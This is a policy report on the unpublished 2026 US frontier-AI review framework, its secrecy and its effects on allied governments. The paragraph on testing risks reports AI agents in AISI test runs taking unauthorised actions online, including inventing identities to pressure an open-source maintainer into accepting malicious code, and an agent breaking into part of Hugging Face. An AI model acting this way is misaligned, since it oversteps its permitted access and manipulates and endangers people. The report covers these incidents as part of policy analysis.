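# How an unpublished US framework for frontier AI affects allied governments

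## The US framework and what outsiders know about it

In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework under which US agencies examine frontier AI models before release, and chose not to publish the text. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the leading closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the files and sell access. Allied governments and their industries use these models, and some allies also run public institutes that test them. None of those governments helped draft the US framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported in the week of the first briefing that only companies inside the process would get details, which left US allies, researchers and policymakers guessing.

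Outsiders know about the framework only from the executive order that called for it, people who talked to reporters after seeing it, and a lawsuit under the US Freedom of Information Act.

### The bodies involved

The most important US body is the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency of the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers; IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* names him as General Joshua Rudd. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office for cyber policy, holds the framework papers and reportedly asked developers to withhold models from British testers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's AI testing body. According to the James Madison Institute,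 a Florida think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily given CAISI models to test before deployment since 2024, and many of the other leading developers have since done the same.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. In the European Union, ENISA is the cybersecurity agency, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Unlike AISI, the AI Office has statutory authority, which comes from the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must then evaluate it, report incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, law firm client note, 2026).

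### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had earlier declined to sign a similar text because he found it too regulatory. According to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the only major difference between the two texts is the length of the government's review, which fell from 90 days to 30.

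Most of the order as signed, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with defending American networks. Section 2(d), for instance, sets up a clearinghouse, now called GOLD EAGLE, through which agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Section 3 covers new models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which protects civilian federal networks) sixty days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. ONCD, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department have a consulting role. Commerce takes part through the director of its standards institute, NIST. The order does not name CAISI, the American office that most resembles AISI, and so gives it no role of its own.

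Section 3(a) requires agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting ONCD, the science adviser, CISA and others. Cyber capability is the only criterion in the clause, so a model that was weak at hacking but dangerous for its knowledge of pathogens would not be covered on this wording. Officials share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the officials.

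Developers who cannot see the threshold cannot tell on their own whether a model crosses it, so Section 3(b)(i) lets them ask. Latham & Watkins warned clients at the time that the exact figure might never become public.

Under Section 3(b)(ii), developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", subject to terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The 30 days are counted back from the planned release to partners, and the order sets no interval between that release and the public one. If a developer plans to release a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government's access could begin on 1 September, two months before public release. Latham & Watkins pointed this out the day after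 the signing, but press coverage tends to omit it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, for example, says the government gets models up to 30 days before "they're released", and leaves the partners out of that sentence. The word "other" also implies that the government is itself the first of the trusted partners, and "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a few hours' access would satisfy the text.

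Under Section 3(b)(iii), the developer and the government choose the partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order does not define a trusted partner, set criteria for choosing one, or provide a rule for when the two sides disagree about a name. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives critical-infrastructure companies as its example of trusted partners.

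Under the disclaimer in Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The legal forum Just Security considers the disclaimer nearly redundant, because a president could not impose such a requirement without an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress, and courts would block the attempt. But the disclaimer applies only to Section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Within two weeks of the signing, the administration had used one of those powers, export control, to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as the Brennan Center (2026) and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describe.

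Commentators have disputed since June how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order set up a de facto licensing regime whatever its wording, and cites the Fable case and OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6, as proof. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer the GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of entities vetted by the federal government. Because the framework was not yet final, the episode shows little about what it requires, but it is good evidence of the conditions under which developers decide whether to take part.

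Section 3 also does not describe any step after the government gets access. It sets no pass mark, gives no power to delay a release, and does not require the agencies to publish what they find. The Congressional Research Service lists gaps that a voluntary design could leave: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to identify the risks.

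The words "ally", "allied" and "foreign" do not appear in the order, and its examples of infrastructure operators (rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities) are domestic. The order does not rule out a foreign government as a trusted partner, or a foreign institute's staff as "researchers" who may see an assessment, but it contains no promise to include either. The Congressional Research Service compares the treatment of covered models to that of dual-use goods, such as sensors and lasers, under the Wassenaar Arrangement. One difference is that some forty governments agree on the Wassenaar control lists and publish them.

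### The finished framework, as people who saw it describe it

On Monday 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August, but declined to say more. Staff-level briefings for companies followed on Tuesday. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the briefings that those three and Meta had yet to see details. A later Axios report, *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, suggests how both could be true. Officials circulated a draft and companies sent back edits. Officials then presented the final version in person and did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have since been working largely from memory.

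The fullest account of the framework's contents is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which draws on several people briefed on the meetings. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. One of Axios' sources later paraphrased the definition as the government telling developers "you know what I mean". The order, by contrast, ties coverage to a measured threshold of cyber capability. Perhaps the classified benchmark supplies the missing precision, or officials may have widened the test from hacking to national security in general, but outsiders cannot tell which.

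The framework excludes open models, whose files anyone can download, and expressly disclaims any restriction on them after release. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico finding that the vetting would cover only US developers' top-tier products and exempt cheaper software. If both reports are right, an allied government worried about a capable Chinese open model should expect no help from this process.

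Axios reported that during the review period, the framework limits employees' access to the model, which must be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from various parts of the administration conduct the review, with no single office in charge, so a foreign institute that wanted to compare results would have no obvious counterpart to call. Weeks later, according to Axios, companies themselves still could not work out how to engage the government or who gets to see the models. The final text has no process for reporting incidents publicly.

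Officials encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible, and discouraged early-stage versions. This is hard to reconcile with the order, under which trusted partners get a model only after the government has had it for up to a month. If the government receives a nearly finished model, either the partners' head start shrinks or the public release is delayed. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell whether it keeps this sequence or instead gives the government access thirty days before general release. An allied institute's place in the queue depends on which is true. If the order's sequence still applies, an institute that is not a trusted partner could wait behind both the US agencies and a list of favoured companies.

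Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a partner under the US framework. The EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond. Two months later, Adam Conner wrote for the legal site Lawfare that it was still an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). A government that does not qualify as a partner might still test a model under its own agreement with the developer, if the framework's nondisclosure terms permit it.

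All of this rests on anonymous sources, most of whom spoke to one outlet about a document they could not take home. Their accounts are consistent with one another, and the White House has not publicly disputed them as far as the reporting shows, but they are weak evidence of the document's exact wording. Semafor's columnist suggests that the government is hiding little because it has little to hide so far. Semafor's news report that the framework would mirror evaluations already under way lends some support to that view.

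### What is classified, what is withheld and what is public

The order classifies the benchmark. Axios reports that the threshold is also classified and that officials will share it with developers and researchers only where they see fit. Most laboratory staff have no security clearance, as *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out, so many of the people who build the models are excluded from this information.

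The order does not classify the framework or require its publication, and many observers had expected to read it. In August the White House treated publication as a matter of discretion. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", an official told Axios. On that account, allies lacked an unclassified document that Washington could have sent them.

The public record consists of the order, a few official remarks, and whatever the lawsuit over the framework has brought out. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August and sued on 1 September. Its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), lists ONCD, the White House science office, Commerce and the Treasury as defendants. Allen objects that the executive now chooses which customers get a technology that could shape "economies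 and governments abroad as well". In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that a coalition from left and right also asked for publication, and that open-source developers had mostly missed the August preview. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

The government's answer came on 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that ONCD declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement with the plaintiff in September. The details come from a small news site that read the letter and its index, Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). ONCD and the other defendants identified 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Even so, the index has taught outsiders more than any official statement:

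- The framework is a seven-page Word document with the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and the date 31 July 2026.
- A seven-page draft executive order of 24 May includes a discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government cites it as the record on the legal basis for the framework.
- The other 28 records, dated 25 June to 17 September, are emails and one letter to AI developers naming the trusted partners that the government had cleared for early access to a covered model.

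The third item shows that the partner system was operating from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's announcement about GPT-5.6 and five weeks before the framework was finished. The government says it is withholding the names because they come from confidential customer lists that ONCD received for national security purposes, so developers apparently propose customers and officials clear them. If so, a foreign ministry or bank would get on the list by first being a developer's customer. It is unclear from the index whether any has done so.

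The government claimed three exemptions from disclosure for the framework itself: national security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat information, and the privileges that protect internal and presidential deliberation. The national security claim is surprising because that exemption by statute protects only properly classified information, and in August an official had implied that the framework was not classified. Either officials have since classified at least part of it, or it always contained classified material and the August remark meant less than it seemed to. Officials had also shown the text to company staff, which is hard to reconcile with a claim of secrecy, though nobody has reported whether those staff held clearances. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds. Classification matters to allies because it means that sharing the framework with them requires a formal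 decision to release it to foreigners, rather than just an official's approval.

No text of the framework has come out since. According to press reports, the White House statements of 25 November and 3 December concern cyber staffing and a separate agreement with companies, and neither made the framework public.

The people in charge have also changed. In November the White House removed Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who had carried out the June order (Hindustan Times, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, will run ONCD until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*). Clayton had already taken over the White House's AI portfolio on 5 October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).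 On 25 November the White House announced that it would reorganise its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council (MeriTalk, *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*). ONCD will become part of that structure, but the announcement gave no completion date (EdexLive, *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*). An ally that had found the right person to ask about the framework in August would have to start again with Clayton in December.

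### The White House Accord

The framework is easy to confuse with a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page Accord on 29 September. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, which relays an analysis by India Narrative, lists four layers of oversight the companies are to maintain: internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that tracks repairs. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no enforceable federal requirement.

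Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. SpaceX, which owns xAI, attended in its place. CNA carried the White House's summary. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls, including controls that keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

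The framework and the Accord overlap in membership but differ in nearly everything else. Under the framework, government officials examine a particular model for a limited time before others get it, and they help decide who gets it next. Under the Accord, the companies monitor themselves continuously and hire their own auditors, and nothing in the reported terms lets the government test a model or influence who the customers are. As the order describes it, the framework assesses how much damage an attacker could do with a model, while the control that the White House singled out in December concerns a model that goes astray without an attacker's involvement.

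Allied governments can at least follow the Accord, since its terms and deadlines are known, and in January they will be able to see whether the companies met them. They may not see any audits, because the White House summary, as CNA reported it, mentions auditors and board reviews but no commitment to publish their findings or share them with other governments.

### Timeline, April to December 2026

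| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| April to May | The White House works out a response to Anthropic's Mythos, a model able to carry out cyberattacks | Hindustan Times |
| 24 May | Date of a draft executive order on AI security, later withheld | Bot Mutiny |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
| 12 June | Export-control order on Claude Fable 5 | Brennan Center, Transformer |
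| 26 June | OpenAI confirms that GPT-5.6 will go first to entities the government has vetted | Stratfor |
| July | GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse starts work | EdexLive |
| 31 July | Date on the finished framework | Bot Mutiny |
| 3 and 4 August | White House announces completion, then briefs selected companies | Axios |
| 1 September | Protect Democracy sues for the text | Allen |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | IANS |
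| 5 October | Clayton takes the White House AI portfolio | DiMolfetta |
| 30 October | ONCD withholds all 30 framework records | Bot Mutiny, The Information |
| November | Cairncross leaves; Clayton becomes acting head of ONCD; White House announces a cyber reorganisation | Hindustan Times, Isenstadt and Curi, MeriTalk |
| 3 December | Task force and Accord signatories agree deadlines | CNA |

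## The view that the United States should review first and keep the rules private

The Trump administration has not published a case for keeping the framework private. On the day officials briefed the companies, the White House did not reply to a reporter's question about its reasons, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. The case presented here therefore draws on what officials have said about related decisions and on analysts who share their worries. It consists of two claims that a person could accept separately, that US agencies should examine new models before anyone else does and that the rules for that examination should stay private. "Private" could mean withholding the rules from the public only or from allies as well. A government can keep a document from the public and still send it to allies in confidence, as the United States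 does with much of its intelligence.

Officials start from the principle that American interests come first. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the fact sheet that accompanied the June order, described the administration's approach as "America First" and promised to protect American critical systems from adversaries. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director until November, had told a conference the year before that the government would put America first by "putting American citizens first" and American companies first (The Record, 2025). Giving the government first access to new models was also a relatively mild proposal when it appeared. In the spring, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* relayed a New York Times report that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not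 to block their release. Others were considering a formal government review.

### A published test would help adversaries and evasive developers

The order does not say why it classifies the benchmark, but there are probably two reasons for keeping the benchmark and the threshold secret. First, a test of hacking skill consists of specific attacks on certain kinds of system, so an adversary who reads it learns which techniques US agencies can recognise and, by elimination, which they cannot. Second, a developer who knows the exact threshold can train a model to score just below it and avoid a month of review.

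US courts accept something like the first premise for intelligence work. In a case unrelated to AI, a privacy group sued the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the court let the office withhold pages that could give adversaries "sufficient information about specific intelligence collection and analysis techniques" to resist them (Department of Justice, 2025). The court was not persuaded that the same exemptions covered other material, including single paragraphs on two pages and eleven further pages in a row. It judged each passage by what it would reveal, and a similar approach to the framework would separate the test from the procedure around it.

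The premise about developers is weaker. According to the White House fact sheet, industry "may assess their models" against the classified benchmark, so officials plan to give access to the companies best placed to tune a model to the test. Developers may also ask whether a model is covered, and a company that asked about several versions could work out roughly where the threshold lies. A defender of secrecy can answer that officials control this access and can report a score without showing the questions, limit the number of requests and change the test from year to year. Exam boards also keep the next paper secret, but they publish the syllabus, the timetable and the appeals process.

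That comparison also shows the argument's limits. As far as outsiders know, the framework's text covers how long the government keeps a model, which officials take part and how the two sides choose partners. An attacker could not learn from this which exploits the NSA tests for, and in August an official described the text as unclassified. The best reply is that some procedural details are sensitive too. A thief could use information about where the government stores an unreleased model, or a list of trusted partners from whom it could be stolen. That is a good reason to black out an address or a list of names, but a poor reason to withhold all seven pages, as ONCD did in October.

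The United States may have little technique to protect, as the columnist in Semafor believes. He compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of accidents, research and regulation to become safe, and argues that nobody expects to certify a model as safe today. Some later reporting fits his view. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that CAISI, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader, a budget of $10 million a year and no recent publications. Its British counterpart has about eight times as much money. But the NSA is responsible for the classified benchmark, and outsiders cannot judge the quality of its work.

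If the columnist is right, the argument that publishing the rules would help adversaries is much weaker, because a thin method would reveal little. He gives a better reason for some secrecy when he says that early knowledge of what coming models can do has strategic value for both attack and defence. That supports classifying test results, but a government could classify every result and still publish its testing rules.

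### Each additional holder is another route for theft

An unreleased model that can break into computers is a valuable target for thieves. Each organisation with access brings its own staff, contractors and machines, any of which a thief might compromise, and foreign governments are already prime targets for spies. The list of holders should therefore be short, and a foreign government should join it only for a strong reason. On the value of such models, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that the theft of "internal models", which companies develop and use before any release, threatens US interests more than anything that happens to public products such as ChatGPT.

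The history of Mythos supports the premise that risk grows with the number of people who have access. Anthropic limited the preview version to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. An unauthorised group still gained access and kept using the model, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report that the access came through a vendor's systems. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* cites a Wall Street Journal report that US officials opposed Anthropic's plan to add roughly 70 organisations. Their reasons, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026), were the potential for misuse and the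 infrastructure that a wider rollout would need.

Suppose, for illustration, that each holder independently has a 1% chance of leaking a model during the early-access period. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 33% for 40 companies. Adding 70 more organisations raises it to about 67%, so the officials' objection to that plan was reasonable on these assumptions. Adding one allied institute to the original 40 raises it only from 33.1% to 33.8%. Excluding an ally would therefore make little difference unless it were far more likely to leak the model than a typical company. If the US government is the only holder, however, adding a second government with the same 1% risk would roughly double the chance of a leak. So the argument for excluding allies is strongest in the first days of a review and weakens as soon as companies start to receive the model.

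Testing can also go wrong when nothing is stolen. In August, AISI disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of its 122 test runs, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. A supporter of US priority can fairly cite this as a risk of having more testers. But an OpenAI agent had broken into part of the company Hugging Face during a test the month before, so the risk exists wherever powerful agents are tested. AISI also published its own count, which is some evidence that it takes the problem seriously.

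One objection to this view is that the United States already trusts some allies with its secrets. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand exchange signals intelligence with the NSA under the Five Eyes arrangement, and the early leak of Mythos came through private companies. Supporters of the view can reply that an arrangement between spy agencies does not automatically extend to a civilian testing institute, let alone to the European Commission, which answers to 27 member states. That is true, but it supports setting conditions on access rather than denying it to all allies. The framework already requires secure storage and detailed logs, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini told clients in its WSGR Data Advisor that a pre-release copy in federal hands would also need robust safeguards. Washington could hold allies to the same standard and refuse access to those that could not meet it.

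None of this bears on the text of the framework. A thief who stole it would have seven pages of procedure and no model.

### The first holder gets time to repair its systems

The senior official who spoke to Politico about British testing relied mainly on this argument. The official said that asking developers to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had tested them was meant to let the government secure US systems before partners received the models. Mint also quoted the official's shorter explanation, "Because they're American companies", and reported the official's claim that Washington had treated earlier frontier models the same way. Washington can go first because the companies are American, and its reason for doing so is to gain time for repairs.

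Attackers as well as defenders can use a model that finds software flaws. Defenders need time to repair a flaw, and an attacker with a similar model could exploit it in the meantime. On this view, a government's first duty is to its own hospitals, power stations and armed forces, so US defenders should have the model before anyone who might pass it on to an attacker, deliberately or through a leak.

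Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department cyber strategist now at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that the administration's strategy after Mythos was to use a "window of opportunity" in which Americans could fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had comparable tools. The think tank CSIS shares this sense of urgency, and its *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges every organisation that uses enterprise software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. In September, Cairncross spoke of "buying time for our systems to become more secure" and warned that a country that fell behind would struggle to catch up, according to CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*.

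The difficulty with this view is that the systems at risk are not purely American. Suppose a US agency uses a new model to find a flaw in an email server that governments across NATO run. If the manufacturer releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed it. Allies who were not warned are the most likely to install it late. If the manufacturer releases no patch and US agencies protect only themselves, allies stay exposed for longer. Both outcomes harm American interests. Ferren gives the example of Japan, where US bases depend on local power, water and communications. Cairncross made a similar point in the same September speech, when he included allied governments among those gaining time and said that "we all face the same threat picture".

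The best answer to the objection is that someone has to go first. Few people can check the flaws that a model reports, and a single coordinator can stop several governments from sending the same report to the same manufacturer. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) reports that Nick Andersen, the acting head of CISA, praised GOLD EAGLE for its "unifying function" in handling AI-assisted reports at scale. The United States is a natural place to begin because it has most of the relevant companies and much of the expertise.

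But a head start justifies only a short wait. Ferren cites estimates that China's leading models trail the best American ones by three to eight months, so allies that waited 30 days for a model would lose between an eighth and a third of that time to prepare. Cairncross told the September audience that AI had exposed problems "latent in this space for decades", and blamed under-resourcing and the neglect of basic security. No government can fix decades of neglect in a month, so a rule that partners must wait until US systems are secure could keep them waiting indefinitely. A wait of a fixed number of days would be easier to defend.

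The head start also applies only to models whose developers cooperate. The framework does not cover open models or Chinese laboratories. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced Chinese open models. If a Chinese company released an open model as good at hacking as Mythos, everyone would get it on the same day. Allies that Washington had kept waiting would then be less prepared for attacks that used it, and so would the American bases they host.

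### American developers and a technology nobody can certify

The remaining argument is that the United States should run the process and keep it informal. The developers are American companies under American law, and Americans would hold their government responsible if one of these companies' models disabled a hospital. Nobody yet knows how to certify a frontier model as safe, so a detailed rulebook would probably lock in mistakes, whereas US officials can change a voluntary process as they learn.

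Cairncross argued against fixed rules at the Black Hat security conference in August, on the day the White House briefed companies on the framework. He said regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours" after going through the official process, and he wanted "a flexible, adaptable structure" for exchanging information with industry. The policy has kept changing. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the president followed the June order with the Accord in September and a Super Intelligence Force in October, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The firm read the Accord as a move away from government scrutiny and towards self-policing.

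Critics complain about the frequent changes. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions that left companies uncertain about the rules. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that the administration's readiness to change its approach quickly "reduces predictability". These complaints are about how the administration uses its freedom, so a supporter could accept them and still prefer a flexible process to a statute.

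It is harder to explain why flexibility needs secrecy, since officials can publish a document, date it and replace it the next month. Secrecy may even defeat the purpose of a voluntary scheme. Semafor reported industry concern that companies outside the August briefing might not volunteer for a process they knew little about. The best counterargument is that a published text is harder to change, because companies build their plans around it, lobbyists defend the clauses they like, and opponents quote the old version against the new one. This argument has some merit, although Section 5(c) of the order already reduces the legal risk by stating that the order creates no legally enforceable rights.

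Whatever its merits at home, that reply does not justify withholding the rules from allied governments. The United States could send London or Canberra a confidential copy without giving lobbyists anything to defend, and could send a new one whenever the rules changed. The developers' nationality gives the United States a claim to decide who tests first, but no reason to hide from other governments how long its testing period lasts or how they might get their own.

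### Secrecy from the public and secrecy from allies

The four arguments support different policies, and only some of them support secrecy at all.

| Argument | Secrecy from the public | Secrecy from allies | A short delay for allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the test | Yes, for the benchmark, threshold and results | Only from allies that cannot protect classified material | No |
| Preventing theft | Only for storage details and names of holders | No, but it supports strict conditions on access to models | Yes, while an ally puts safeguards in place |
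| Time for repairs | Yes, for flaws that nobody has repaired | No | Yes, for a fixed period |
| American developers and flexible rules | Weakly, for rules that are still changing | No | Weakly |

The argument for keeping the rules secret from allies needs further premises. One is that allies cannot keep the text secret, so sharing it would amount to publishing it. A document sent to the European Commission and 27 national governments might well reach the press. A leak is less likely if the text goes only to one or two close intelligence partners, and it would do little harm if the text contains only procedure.

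Another possible premise is that Washington wants to use some of the software flaws that new models find. An agency that hoped to break into foreign networks would not want allies to repair the same software first. The White House fact sheet says the national cyber strategy is meant to make the most of American capabilities "for both offensive and defensive missions", and the NSA, a spy agency, decides which models the framework covers. No official has given this as a reason for withholding the framework. If it were the reason, it would justify delaying access to models and withholding test results, but publishing the rules would still reveal little.

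A third premise is that secrecy strengthens Washington's bargaining position. A government that does not know the rules cannot easily argue that Washington has broken them, or ask for the same terms as another ally. US officials can then offer access case by case in return for something else. This premise explains secrecy from allies better than any of the public arguments do, but it concerns US advantage rather than security, and there is no direct evidence that officials hold it.

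Officials and companies have publicly described something closer to a short delay for allies. The official who spoke to Politico said partners get access after the United States. When Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, it said it was working with the government to reach more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible" (Stan, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models*). AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so if US agencies always go first, as the official claimed, they still left time for a British test.

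## The view that the rules should be shared with allies or published

Some critics of the secrecy want the US government to give allied governments the rules in confidence, along with early access to models. Others want the White House to publish the rules, or Congress to write them into law. Publication would make the rules available to every government, not just those given a confidential copy, but it would not provide early access to models.

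The rules are also only part of what an ally might want.

| Item | Use to an ally | Shared in confidence | Published or put in statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold | To predict which models US agencies will review | Yes, if the ally can hold classified material | Only a public substitute, such as a limit on computing power |
| The procedure | To know how long a review lasts and how to become a trusted partner | Yes | Yes |
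| Test results | To warn hospitals and utilities about what a model can do | If Washington agrees | In redacted form |
| The model itself | To run its own tests before release | Yes, as a trusted partner | No |
| A right to be consulted | To object before a rule or restriction takes effect | If Washington agrees | Only through public comment |

Reading the framework and testing a model are separate forms of access, and an ally can have one without the other. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, although nothing public suggests that Britain has read the framework. A ministry that read all seven pages might learn when its turn for access would come, but reading them would not give it a model to test.

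### Sharing in confidence

In June, ten days after the export-control order on Anthropic's models, Ferren called for closer work with allies. He argues that AI will help defenders more than attackers only if as many defenders as possible have it, even if some malicious actors get it too. That reasoning applies to defenders in allied countries as well as American ones. He also makes the commercial argument that foreign partners will not choose American AI over China's if Washington keeps restricting access "without warning or coordination". He wants allies to have wider access to models and some notice before a restriction, and he wants officials to decide on restrictions openly and consistently.

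Omran Sharaf of the United Arab Emirates put more weight on consultation, telling Axios in July that the United States should include its partners so that standards are not imposed on them. Sharing the finished framework would not meet that request, because no ally helped to write it. British analysts are more concerned with access to the model itself. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence think tank RUSI, describes the June order as giving the US government an "exclusive" preview.

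Confidential sharing needs no act of Congress, and it addresses most of the security worries about publication, since Washington can choose recipients that protect secrets well. But those recipients would probably be the few governments that already exchange intelligence with the United States. Japan, the UAE and most EU members would have to guess at the rules, and they might suspect that others had better terms. Even a favoured ally would have trouble using what it received. If Britain got the framework on condition that nobody else saw it, ministers could not explain it to Parliament or tell a British bank how to apply for early access.

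The best reply is that sharing can start with a few governments and expand, and that sharing with only some governments still protects more people than sharing with none. Sharing works better if every member of a named group gets the same text, because no member then has to wonder what terms the others got.

### Rasser's review agency

Martijn Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, has such a group in mind, but he would first change the American process. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, separates two problems. The government lacks a trusted body to evaluate models, and it lacks a law designed for acting on what an evaluation finds. In June officials acted after Amazon reported a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and it is unclear whether anyone independent had checked the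 claim. Rasser wants Congress to solve both problems together:

1. Congress turns CAISI into an independent agency. Its leaders serve fixed, staggered terms, and its money comes from Congress rather than from fees on industry.
2. The agency reviews each frontier model for 30 days before release, largely in parallel with the developer's own testing. Accredited outside evaluators validate the work, and the agency writes down its findings.
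3. If someone reports an acute threat from a model, the agency has 72 hours to check that specific claim against the results of its earlier review. It can then issue a temporary order, which lapses unless a written determination follows within 30 days. Courts can review the order.
4. The remedy matches the danger. A narrow flaw in a model's safeguards calls for a patch and monitoring. A moderate increase in the risk of misuse leads to narrower access and more logging, and a dangerous capability behind weak safeguards leads to temporary restrictions. Only an acute threat to national security justifies an emergency order.
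5. The United States and its allies recognise one another's security evaluations, then agree common test standards, and in the long run align their export controls. Rasser would start with an existing network of ten governments that work on AI measurement and evaluation, and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

Allies would get a procedure they could read, unclassified findings on each model and less risk of a sudden worldwide shutdown. Their companies would avoid repeating the same tests in several countries. Rasser expects that an American review would help sales abroad, much as FedRAMP, the US government's shared security approval for cloud services, helped providers sell to federal agencies.

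However, his plan does not promise allies early access to models or a say during the 72-hour review. If the agency restricted a model that a Dutch hospital relied on, the hospital might not find out until the service stopped. He also does not name the UAE among the governments he would add.

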